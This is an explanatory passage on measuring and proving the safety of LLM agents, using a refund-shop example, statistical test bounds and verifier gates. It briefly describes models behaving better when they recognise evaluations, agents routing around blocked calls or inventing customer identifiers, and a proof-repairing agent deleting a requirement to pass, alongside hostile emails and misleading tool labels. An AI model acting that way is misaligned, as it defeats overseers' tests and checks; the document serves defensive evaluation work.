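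The exact calculation takes too long for large tasks, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. A gate that uses it may block some harmless actions, but the approximation won't cause it to miss a violation.

### New models, new prompts and new attackers

Each of these calculations applies only to the agent that produced the data, so the shop needs to measure again after changing the prompt or updating the language model. A prompt that tells the agent to ask fewer questions might reduce unclear attempts from 0.049 to 0.01 but raise wrong refunds from 0.001 to 0.005. The true value would then fall outside the old range of 0.0005 to 0.003.

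Attackers can cause much larger changes because they search for inputs that make the agent fail. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found that one open model's calculated chance of producing harmful output rose from 0.004 to about 0.9 when an attacker could choose the prompt. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change how often the tools fail. This is plausible for a tool that reads only trusted files, but much less so for a classifier that reads customers' emails.

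A Markov decision process can include attacks as open choices, as the retry loop did with hostile emails. The loop's worst case of 5.3% covers any mixture of the two kinds of email in the table, but not an email whose wording causes a wrong refund half the time. The shop could cover all hostile emails by assuming that they can make the language model call any tool with any arguments. The worst-case probability would then be zero for violations that the gate always blocks and 100% for refunding the toaster instead of the kettle. Any figure between these extremes depends on an assumption about how much an attacker can influence the language model.

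## What test runs can show about rare failures

If the shop has no Markov chain that it trusts, it can still run the agent many times and count the wrong refunds. Statistical model checking, which Legay and Delahaye (2010) survey in *Statistical Model Checking*, works this way. Software runs the system, checks each trace against the formal rule, and uses the counts to decide whether the probability of a violation is below some limit. The system only has to run, so nobody needs to define its states or inspect the language model's internals. The shop can choose how small to make the risk of a wrong answer.

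The three-state automaton can check each trace against R1. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a tool that checks recorded traces against temporal rules, including rules about the arguments of calls, without using a language model as a judge. To detect a wrong refund, the shop has to know the right answer to each test. For example, it could write a test email about a broken toaster and count any refund for the kettle as a violation.

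### A record with no failures

Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order with probability `p` in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that `n` runs are all clean is `(1 − p)ⁿ`. After a clean record, the shop can rule out any value of `p` that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The 95% upper limit is therefore the value that solves:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`

Taking logarithms gives `n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05`, which is about −3. For small `p`, `ln(1 − p)` is close to `−p`, so the limit is about `3/n`. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still pass that test 5% of the time.

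Common testing advice calls for far too few runs to rule out rare failures. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 50 reruns with no failures for high-risk tests, such as those involving personal data. Fifty clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, and an agent that fails once in 100 runs would pass 61% of the time.

A clean record is even weaker evidence that a rare failure has become rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.6%. The same result gives little support to a developer's claim that an update has halved the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, because a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

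The shop may instead want to estimate the rate, whatever it turns out to be. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed rate differs from the true one by `ε` or more to `2e^(−2nε²)`. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of error, `δ`, gives the number of runs:

`n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

For `ε = 0.001` and `δ = 0.05`, the shop needs about 1.84 million runs. It needs so many because the formula has to work for every possible rate, including 50%, where results vary the most. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the count. For `ε = 0.01`, this interval needs at most 9,701 runs, while the formula above needs 18,445. When no run fails, the interval's one-sided version gives the `3/n` rule.

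According to *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), proving which action best helps an agent recover from a failure would typically take hundreds or thousands of runs per action, because the actions' success rates often differ by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Stopping a test early

The shop has to choose before testing how many failures to allow. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs, compared with 30,000 for a test that allows none. If the shop plans for 30,000 clean runs and extends the test to 47,000 only after seeing one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has two chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

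A similar error can occur when software recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stops once the interval looks narrow enough. Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten tools with an early-stopping mode used a sound method by default. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) used one of the other eight, MultiVeSta, to analyse a simulation containing one language-model agent, and the tool stopped after 20 runs. It was measuring an average that varied little. For a rare failure, 20 runs without a failure would leave an upper limit of about 14% on the failure rate.

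Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows early stopping without this problem. Suppose the shop would accept a wrong-refund rate of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 1,000, and will tolerate about a 5% risk of rejecting an agent with the good rate and about a 5% risk of accepting one with the bad rate. The score starts at 1. After each run, software multiplies it by the probability of that result at the bad rate divided by its probability at the good rate. A wrong refund multiplies the score by 10, and a clean run multiplies it by about 0.9991. The shop rejects the agent if the score reaches 19 and accepts it if the score falls to 1/19.

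| Results | Decision |
|---|---|
| No failures in about 3,270 runs | Accept |
| One failure in about 5,830 runs | Accept |
| Two failures within the first 1,840 runs | Reject |

A test with a fixed number of runs and similar error risks would need about 6,300 runs. Acceptance by the sequential test shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and if the true rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, either decision counts as correct. When there are no failures, the sequential test doesn't improve on the `3/n` rule. But it is fairer to a good agent than requiring 3,000 clean runs, a requirement that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail 26% of the time.

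*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the same method to checking whether an agent's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. It reports that a fixed test needs 109 runs, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 if the rate hasn't fallen and 34 if it has. But the paper's formula gives an average of about 54 for the sequential test in both cases, which is still roughly half the number for the fixed test.

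### From one step to a thousand

ITWeb reported Garman's figure of about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops with a 0.1% error rate in each. The figure comes from multiplying the chances of success in each loop, though `0.999¹⁰⁰⁰` is closer to 37%. This assumes that errors in different loops are independent and that any error ruins the run. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, the chance of success would be about 61%.

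Whether errors at different steps are independent matters even more. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps and each step has an error rate of 0.1%. If the agent misreads the task at the start of one run in 1,000 and then gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no other errors, 99.9% of runs succeed. If every run instead contains exactly one error at a random step, no run succeeds.

However the errors are related, the chance of at least one error in a run is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step, which is called the union bound. For 1,000 steps with a 0.1% chance of error at each, the sum is 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. If the chance at each step is 1 in 100,000, the chance of any error in the 1,000 steps is at most 1%.

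Showing such a low rate for single steps would take about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. The shop could instead treat each whole run as one test. About 300 runs without a failure would show that fewer than 1% fail, and at 1,000 steps each, they would also total 300,000 steps. Only the runs would then have to be independent, which is a safer assumption because, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out, each step of an agent depends on what came before.

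Whole-run tests are less practical for checking whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own servers. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what evaluators can conclude if the agent never passes a milestone. If it fails ten tests at each of four milestones, they can certify with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this limit holds for up to 169 attempts at single milestones, or 185 with a more detailed computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit holds for only ten attempts.

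Their bound adds up the possible ways of finishing, so it doesn't need independence. But it assumes that nothing in the agent's history can raise its chance of passing a milestone above the chance measured in the test. Suppose a task has two milestones, and a hidden condition, present in one campaign in ten, makes the agent pass both. Without that condition, it passes neither. Tests of each milestone in fresh campaigns would show a 10% success rate, and multiplying the two rates would suggest a 1% chance of completing the task, when the true chance is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the milestone tests do not check this assumption.

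### Measured limits for language-model agents

In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) applied an exact bound to agents that choose tools from a public registry where anyone can publish. The registry held 300 tools, and search software showed the agent the ten that best matched its task. In each of ten rounds, another language model added five misleading tools, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. Some had labels such as "[official]" but didn't do what the user wanted. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in every round.

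After 1,000 trials for each test, they calculated a 95% upper limit on the chance of success:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One choice, no added tools | 71% to 77% correct |
| Ten rounds with misleading labels | At most about 20% succeed |
| Ten rounds with tools that ask for administrator rights | At most about 65% succeed |

Part of the drop comes from requiring ten good choices instead of one. The limit with misleading labels and a single round was 50%, which is a fairer comparison with the first row. The four models tested were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. But the method treats each ten-round trial as one yes-or-no result, so it needs no assumption about how the rounds affect one another.

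Yeon and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the agents' success rate because they wanted to show that the agents were unreliable. A shop deciding whether to deploy an agent needs an upper limit on the failure rate. For failures as common as these, 1,000 runs are plenty, but for a rare failure, 1,000 runs without one still leave an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate.

The shop may also worry about kinds of failure it has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session contains a new kind. The method is like a gambler betting that this chance is below, say, 10%. In a simple version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10%, the bet is fair, because `0.9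 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1`. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses money on average. The gambler therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the starting stake while the true chance is still 10% or more. Developers can check after every session and stop when the gambler's money reaches that level.

Li and colleagues tested a refined version on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified failures and software had grouped them into 538 kinds. In 1,000 simulated tests that drew sessions at random, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A 10% bound would be a very weak guarantee for an agent that moves money. The bound also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, and Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure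 too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

### When live use differs from the test

These limits apply only to the kinds of runs the shop sampled. Suppose one customer in 1,000 writes in a way that always makes the agent refund the wrong order. If the shop collects 100 real emails and runs each 300 times, it has 30,000 runs, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 emails is of this kind. Repeating the emails doesn't help, because it only tests how the language model's randomness affects the same 100 emails. The shop could then see no failures and claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

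Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between the mix of tasks in testing and in live use. If complicated emails make up 1% of the tests but 10% of live traffic, each new failure on a complicated email counts as ten. The correction fails if nobody knows the proportions or if the tests leave out a kind of email.

Attackers cause a harder problem because they choose what their emails say. If one email in a million contains wording that causes a wrong refund, 30,000 random tests have a 3% chance of including such an email, but an attacker who discovers the wording can use it every time. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking doesn't work for systems in which some choices are random and others have no assigned probability, because sampling requires a probability for every choice.

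The shop can hire people to attack the agent, but a failed attack is evidence of safety only if it would probably have worked on an unsafe agent. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A safe system is therefore nine times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand the attack. One failed attack is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the attack works equally well on safe and unsafe systems, its failure is no evidence. The shop would have to estimate these rates, and a future attacker might be more skilled than the people it hired.

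A language model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If an agent recognised 80% of its tests and always behaved well in those, only 6,000 of 30,000 clean runs would be informative. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and even that assumes the remaining tests resemble live use.

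A team has to restart its count of clean runs whenever it changes the prompt or language model, just as it would have to re-estimate the probabilities in a Markov chain. Bhardwaj's tests can detect a large drop in quality with about 100 runs, which a team could repeat after each change. But if a prompt edit raised the rate of wrong refunds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing no wrong refunds in 100 runs.

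## The cost in time, computing and unfinished tasks

If the shop edits the prompt, it must repeat all 30,000 test runs, but a proof about the gate remains valid. In one of the tests described below, a simple support agent used about 32,000 tokens per conversation, counting everything the language model read and wrote. At that rate, each set of 30,000 runs uses about a billion tokens.

The work for a proof follows a different pattern. The shop first has to model the workflow, write the rules and prove that they hold. It has to do more work whenever somebody changes anything the proof covers. The gate also adds some time to every action for as long as the agent is in use.

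If a task has 50 actions and the gate takes 5 milliseconds for each, the gate adds a quarter of a second to the task. If a second language model reviews every action and takes two seconds for each, the reviews add 100 seconds. A customer in a live chat would notice that delay, though it might not matter for an agent that sorts invoices overnight.

### Measured delays

Few developers of gates have published how long their checks take. Dantas and colleagues found no figure in milliseconds for five of six enforcement systems. The published times come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

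| Check | When it runs | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APSIS, searching a workflow for known bugs | Once per version of the workflow | 0.7 seconds (median) | One workflow |
| OpenShell, comparing a proposed policy with the current one | Once per policy change | About 1 second | The whole automatic approval |
| NuSMV, checking a plan written in English | Once per plan | 47 seconds | GPT-5's translation as well as the model checker |
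| ProbGuard, calculating a risk | During the run | About 0.1 seconds | One calculation in a driving simulator |

Graph checks run before deployment, so customers don't wait for them, and Agentproof's structural checks took only about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The plan check, however, would make a customer wait 47 seconds before the agent did anything. ProbGuard takes a tenth of a second per action, which would add five seconds to a task with 50 actions.

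A gate that calls an SMT solver at every action, as Agent-C does, also needs a time limit. Most queries about refunds are easy, but solving time can grow very quickly with the number of conditions. If the solver hasn't finished within the limit, the gate has to block the call, or the argument that it constrains every model no longer holds.

The check itself may be a small part of the delay, because after each block the language model has to produce another call.

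### The Verifier Tax study

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how blocking affects whole tasks. They used τ-bench, the set of simulated airline and retail conversations on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 165 tasks three times in each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

In the simplest design, the language model calls tools directly. A design called Triad divides each turn among a planner, an actor and a verifier, all the same model with different prompts. The verifier can reject a call and explain why, and the actor tries again. Triad-Safety also puts the airline's or shop's policy rules into the verifier's prompt. After three rejections in one turn, both Triad designs carry out the last proposal anyway.

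A script then searched the records for three kinds of violation: changing data before an identity check, carrying out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit confirmation, and using made-up details such as an order number. The safe success rate is the share of tasks the agent finished correctly without any violation. Each cell below shows the share of tasks finished, followed by the safe success rate.

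| Model and domain | Direct tool calls | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden calls, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. After a block, the agent finished from almost none to 21% of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues say the blocking failed because the agents found other unsafe routes, but add that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

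The agents were bad at these tasks even without the verifier, with safe success rates between 0% and 2.6%. Adding the verifier barely changed the share of tasks they finished, and it slightly raised the safe success rate for GLM-4-9B. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that blocking caused the low safe success rates.

The recovery figures are weaker than they look, too. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the "near zero" recovery from safety rejections comes from three cases. A larger comparison covers all 1,980 episodes that had a verifier:

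| What happened in the episode | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Episodes with a rejection but no tool error did less than three percentage points worse than episodes with neither, which may be partly because harder tasks lead to more rejections. Tool errors, such as badly formatted calls, seem to have hurt performance more.

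The 94% is also unlikely to cover made-up details, the most common violation. The script found these in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, so at least 280 of the 345 episodes in each design had them. If those 280 violations were the 6% that the verifier missed, it would have rejected more than 4,000 others in that setting alone. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections, over 95% of which consisted of a single rejection.

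Sah and colleagues describe a retail episode without a verifier in which a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this and the agent finished the task. That is a real violation, but the script may also have counted harmless behaviour. The study's definition includes any identifier that the agent did not retrieve from the system, which would cover an order number typed by the customer. The appendix presents one GPT-OSS-20B airline run with Triad-Safety as a safe recovery, although the customer typed both the user ID and the reservation number. The safe success rate for that setting is 0.0%, so either the run wasn't counted or the script marked it as unsafe.

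Accepting the last proposal after three rejections affected only 28 episodes. When the team counted those as failures, only one of the success rates changed, by 0.3 percentage points. Allowing more turns didn't help much either in a separate set of retail runs. Raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further to 80 had no effect.

The best-supported result is that the designs with a verifier used more computing. They made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the language model and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Tokens rose faster than calls because each call also included the growing record of plans and rejections. GPT-OSS-20B's average on airline tasks rose from 32,500 tokens to 90,100 with Triad-Safety. With Triad, one in twenty of GLM-4-9B's airline episodes used about 355,000 tokens or more.

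GLM-4-9B safely finished one of its 150 airline episodes without a verifier and eight with Triad. Triad raised total use from about 9 million tokens to about 19 million, but lowered use per safely finished task from about 9 million to 2.4 million. Both per-task figures are unreliable because they rest on so few successes.

None of this measures the cost of a formal gate, because the verifier was a prompted language model that judged calls one turn at a time and kept no lasting record of which safety conditions the agent had met. A gate written in ordinary code uses no tokens to check a call, though the agent uses some when it has to respond to a block. Sah and colleagues recommend moving in this direction, with a gate that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained from an earlier tool call. In the shop, the gate would also have to accept identifiers typed by the customer, or the agent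 could never look up its first order. Comparing an identifier with a short list takes almost no time.

### Giving the agent a permitted next step

Stronger models have done much better on the same benchmark with a formal gate. Agent-C raised the share of tasks finished within the policy by an average of about four percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also finished more medical tasks with Hong and colleagues' 23 hand-coded rules than without them. These tests differ from the Verifier Tax study in both the model and the gate, so they can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. But they show that blocking doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks.

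How many tasks an agent finishes probably depends heavily on what it can do after a block. VeriGuard's agents finished no tasks when a violation ended the run, but they finished most tasks when they could make a new plan. In the airline run from the appendix of the Verifier Tax study, the agent tried to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify for a refund. The verifier rejected the call, identified the condition the ticket failed and suggested a transfer to a human. The agent eventually made the transfer, which was the correct outcome.

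A formal gate can often produce such a message from the rule itself. If the R1 automaton is in *waiting* and the agent calls `issue_refund`, only a successful identity check would help, so the gate can name `verify_identity` in its reply. For R2, it can name `ask_manager`. If no sequence of permitted calls leads to a refund, the gate can pass the case to a person with the record of what the agent has already done.

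A detailed message can also do harm if the language model supplies the facts that the gate checks. An agent told that `manager_approved` must be true may set it to true in the next call, unless the gate reads the approval from the shop's own records.

Unfinished tasks take up staff time. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day, the gate wrongly stops 5% of them, and a person spends five minutes on each stopped conversation, that adds more than four hours of work a day. The shop would save far more time by fixing an overly strict rule than by making the gate a few milliseconds faster.

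### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the largest burden of formal verification was writing the proofs. The LessWrong post *please measure verification burden* gives a typical guess by a project manager that a program written in two months might take a postdoctoral researcher two to three years to prove correct. The post calls such estimates unscientific.

AI has changed this sharply in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. A fuzz test can't try every input, so the team turned each test's expected outcome into a formal specification.

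EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that proofs covering 239 entry points (places where a test feeds data into a library) took a few weeks. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, a small program that accepts only valid logical steps, checked them.

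*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says Claude wrote a billion lines, which may include drafts. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them. The work also uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of ordinary tests had missed it.

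In November, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, four weeks. People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean. To test the system, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the agents proved that the copy was insecure.

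Most of the work went into connecting the mathematics to the running program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the compiled program follows it. The agents marked about 1% of the code for human review. The project did not cover the whole app, and it could build on earlier verification by the Signal Foundation, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes.

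DeepMind has not disclosed what the work cost, but two other projects give some idea of prices. Inc. Russia reports that a university team's AI tool completed a verification of Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the output tokens for that proof would cost about $300,000 at $50 per million.

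This works out at a little over two cents per line. At that rate, the 7,800-line compiler proof in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) would have cost about $180, excluding input tokens and people's time. The proof took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months.

### What cheaper proofs mean for a gate

The shop's gate is far smaller than Signal's encryption code. Although the language model remains unproved, a developer could now reasonably expect to prove the gate, the policy engine and tools such as `verify_identity` correct, even at a small company with no formal methods specialist.

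The shop still has to choose the right property to prove. The proofs about the 123 libraries show that programs don't crash, but a gate could run without crashing and still allow every refund. The shop needs a proof that the gate allows a call only when R1 to R3 permit it. This is closer to the Signal work, where experts had to decide what "secure" meant before the agents could prove anything.

The Claude proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. To rule out the double payment from two simultaneous refund calls, the shop needs a formal model in which calls can overlap.

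As proofs take less effort, writing specifications takes up a larger share of the human work. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must define how a program should behave before AI can verify it. According to Xataka, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind objects to letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, comparing this to a student taking an exam they wrote. In Inc. Russia's report, the heads of the verification company Proofcraft warn that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security.

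The human work may not have to grow with the amount of code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes using AI to translate 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal logic from Rocq into Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. People defined once what counts as a correct translation, and software used that definition to generate the specification for each statement. The project reportedly took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand.

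One general requirement for the shop might be that no tool changes any order except the one named in the call. Software could generate a version of this requirement for every tool. R2 would still need its own specification because it concerns only refunds. The textbook was easier in this respect because every statement needed the same kind of correctness. A company whose tools each have their own exceptions will save less.

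### Proving again after a change

Agents change often, and each kind of change makes different evidence out of date.

| Change | What the shop has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New prompt or language model | Test runs and measured probabilities |
| New policy rule | The containment query |
| New step in a fixed workflow | The graph search |
| New version of the gate's code | The proof about the gate |
| New tool, or new behaviour in an old one | The formal model of the tool, then every proof that uses it |

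The containment query and graph search take about a second, so the shop can run them automatically before each release. Proofs about code used to be much harder to maintain, because rewriting one function could break hundreds of steps that depended on it. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which verified a cryptographic library, updates it conservatively because the audits take so long.

When Claude fixed bugs in the open-source libraries, it also wrote new proofs for the changed software, according to RBC-Ukraine, and Anthropic expects reusing proofs to reduce the cost further. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes a 39,000-line verification of part of Move, a language for blockchain programs. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

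If an agent repairs proofs, the shop has to prevent it from changing the specification. Suppose a new version of the gate omits the check for a manager's approval. The proof of R2 fails, and the agent could make it pass by restoring the check or by deleting the requirement. Keeping the specification in a file the agent can't edit leaves only the first option. That file will usually be short, and a person should approve any change to it.

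A change in a tool is the easiest to miss. Suppose `issue_refund` starts accepting other currencies, with the amount and the currency in separate fields. A rule that only compares the amount with 100 would then allow a refund of £100, which is worth more than $100. The old proof still passes, since nobody has changed the policy or its formal model. The shop therefore needs to review the model whenever a tool has a new version, even if every automatic check succeeds.

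### Doing less work while the customer waits

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to do as much checking as possible before deployment. If the automaton for R1 is built in advance, the gate only has to look up the next state and doesn't need a solver. Rules about running totals, such as a daily spending cap, require some arithmetic at run time, but adding two numbers is also fast.

Checking plans in advance can also save time. If most customers want a refund or a replacement, the shop can verify one plan for each before deployment and let the agent choose between them. Only unusual cases would then need a new plan and have to wait while software checks it.

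The gate can also store earlier decisions, but only if it stores everything each decision depended on. Permission to read the product catalogue may stay the same all day, but permission to refund an order changes as soon as the shop pays the refund, so a gate that reused its earlier "allow" would break R3. For most refunds, looking up a stored decision would take about as long as making a new one. Storing results is more useful for slow proofs, as long as the shop discards the stored results when the policy, the code or the prover changes.

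Slow checks are best kept for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose only two of the 50 actions in the example move money. If the 5-millisecond gate checks all 50 and a second language model reviews only the two payments, the total delay is 4.25 seconds, compared with more than 100 seconds if the model reviews everything. The shop could also have a human review only the payments, since a reviewer who sees two requests a day is more likely to read them than one who sees fifty.

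The gate still has to record the other 48 actions, even if nobody reviews them. R1 depends on an identity check that doesn't move any money, and a rule about private data depends on what the agent has read. If the gate skipped those events to save time, it would lack the facts it needs when the agent asks to pay.

Someone also has to decide which actions count as hard to undo, and the action's name isn't enough to determine that. Railway's 48-hour undo, for instance, applied to deletions made through the dashboard but not to the PocketOS agent's deletion. A policy that classed "delete a database" as reversible because dashboard deletions could be undone would have let the agent's call through with only the quick check.

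## Where the guarantee ends

The language model remains unverified even when the gate is verified. The proofs about the gate also depend on assumptions about the systems around it. If one of those assumptions is false, the shop can lose money even though the proofs are correct.

### Why the language model stays unproved

Researchers prove facts about neural networks, but mostly narrow ones about small networks. The property they prove most often is local robustness. If a network labels a photo as a stop sign, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixels differ from the photo's by at most a small amount.

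*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the networks on which 13 verifiers competed. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had 68,000 to 76,000 because the organisers of that test deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. Mistral 7B, a small language model by current standards, is about 50 times as large as the image classifier and nearly 100,000 times as large as those transformers.

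The competition also included a test on text, with classifiers of about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers checked only the small classifier that took that list as input. A proof in this test therefore doesn't cover the language model.

Larger networks are harder to verify exactly because of how they calculate. Many use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Over a range of inputs, a neuron may do either, so an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. Thirty such neurons give more than a billion combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponential time in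 the worst case.

Verifiers save time by calculating the range of values that each layer can produce. Suppose `x` and `y` both lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes `x + y` and `x − y`. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, a verifier that stores only these ranges computes a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. The true range is −2 to 2, because `y` cancels out. Over many layers, such errors can make the ranges too wide to prove anything useful.

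Better methods keep track of the cancellation, but they need much more memory. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a network with a single very wide hidden layer needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics chip. Splitting the work between two chips halved the memory on each, but the same technique gave far looser ranges on deeper networks. Even on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the verifier that won the competition failed to finish 5% of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

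A much faster verifier would still need a formal statement of what to prove. For the refund agent, the shop might want "if the customer says the toaster is broken, the agent refunds the toaster". But nobody has a mathematical definition of all the emails that say a toaster is broken. The shop could list 1,000 such emails and prove the result for those, but the next customer may write something else. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes verifying language models as an urgent need. It suggests studying them through simpler machines, such as automata, whose abilities theorists already understand.

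### Rice's theorem and bounded memory

Some critics argue that formal verification is impossible in principle, often citing Rice's theorem from the 1950s. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or that none has.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) extend this kind of result to agents that can run code in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the first program finishes. A method that could predict the safety of every such agent could therefore tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. They also show that every predictor is wrong about some agent, namely one that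 runs the predictor on its own description and then does the opposite of the prediction.

This rules out a universal checker, but developers can still prove that a particular agent is safe. The refund agent has four tools and 16 states, and a short search covers all of them. If the shop also lets the agent write and run programs, the gate can refuse any program it can't prove safe. Franco and Gershenson call such safeguards imperfect, and this gate would indeed refuse some harmless programs, but it need not let any dangerous ones through.

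Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Franco and Gershenson show that an algorithm can always decide whether an agent is safe if its context, the values it handles and its running time are limited. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far more than any computer could list. So in practice, the size of the formal model matters much more than Rice's theorem.

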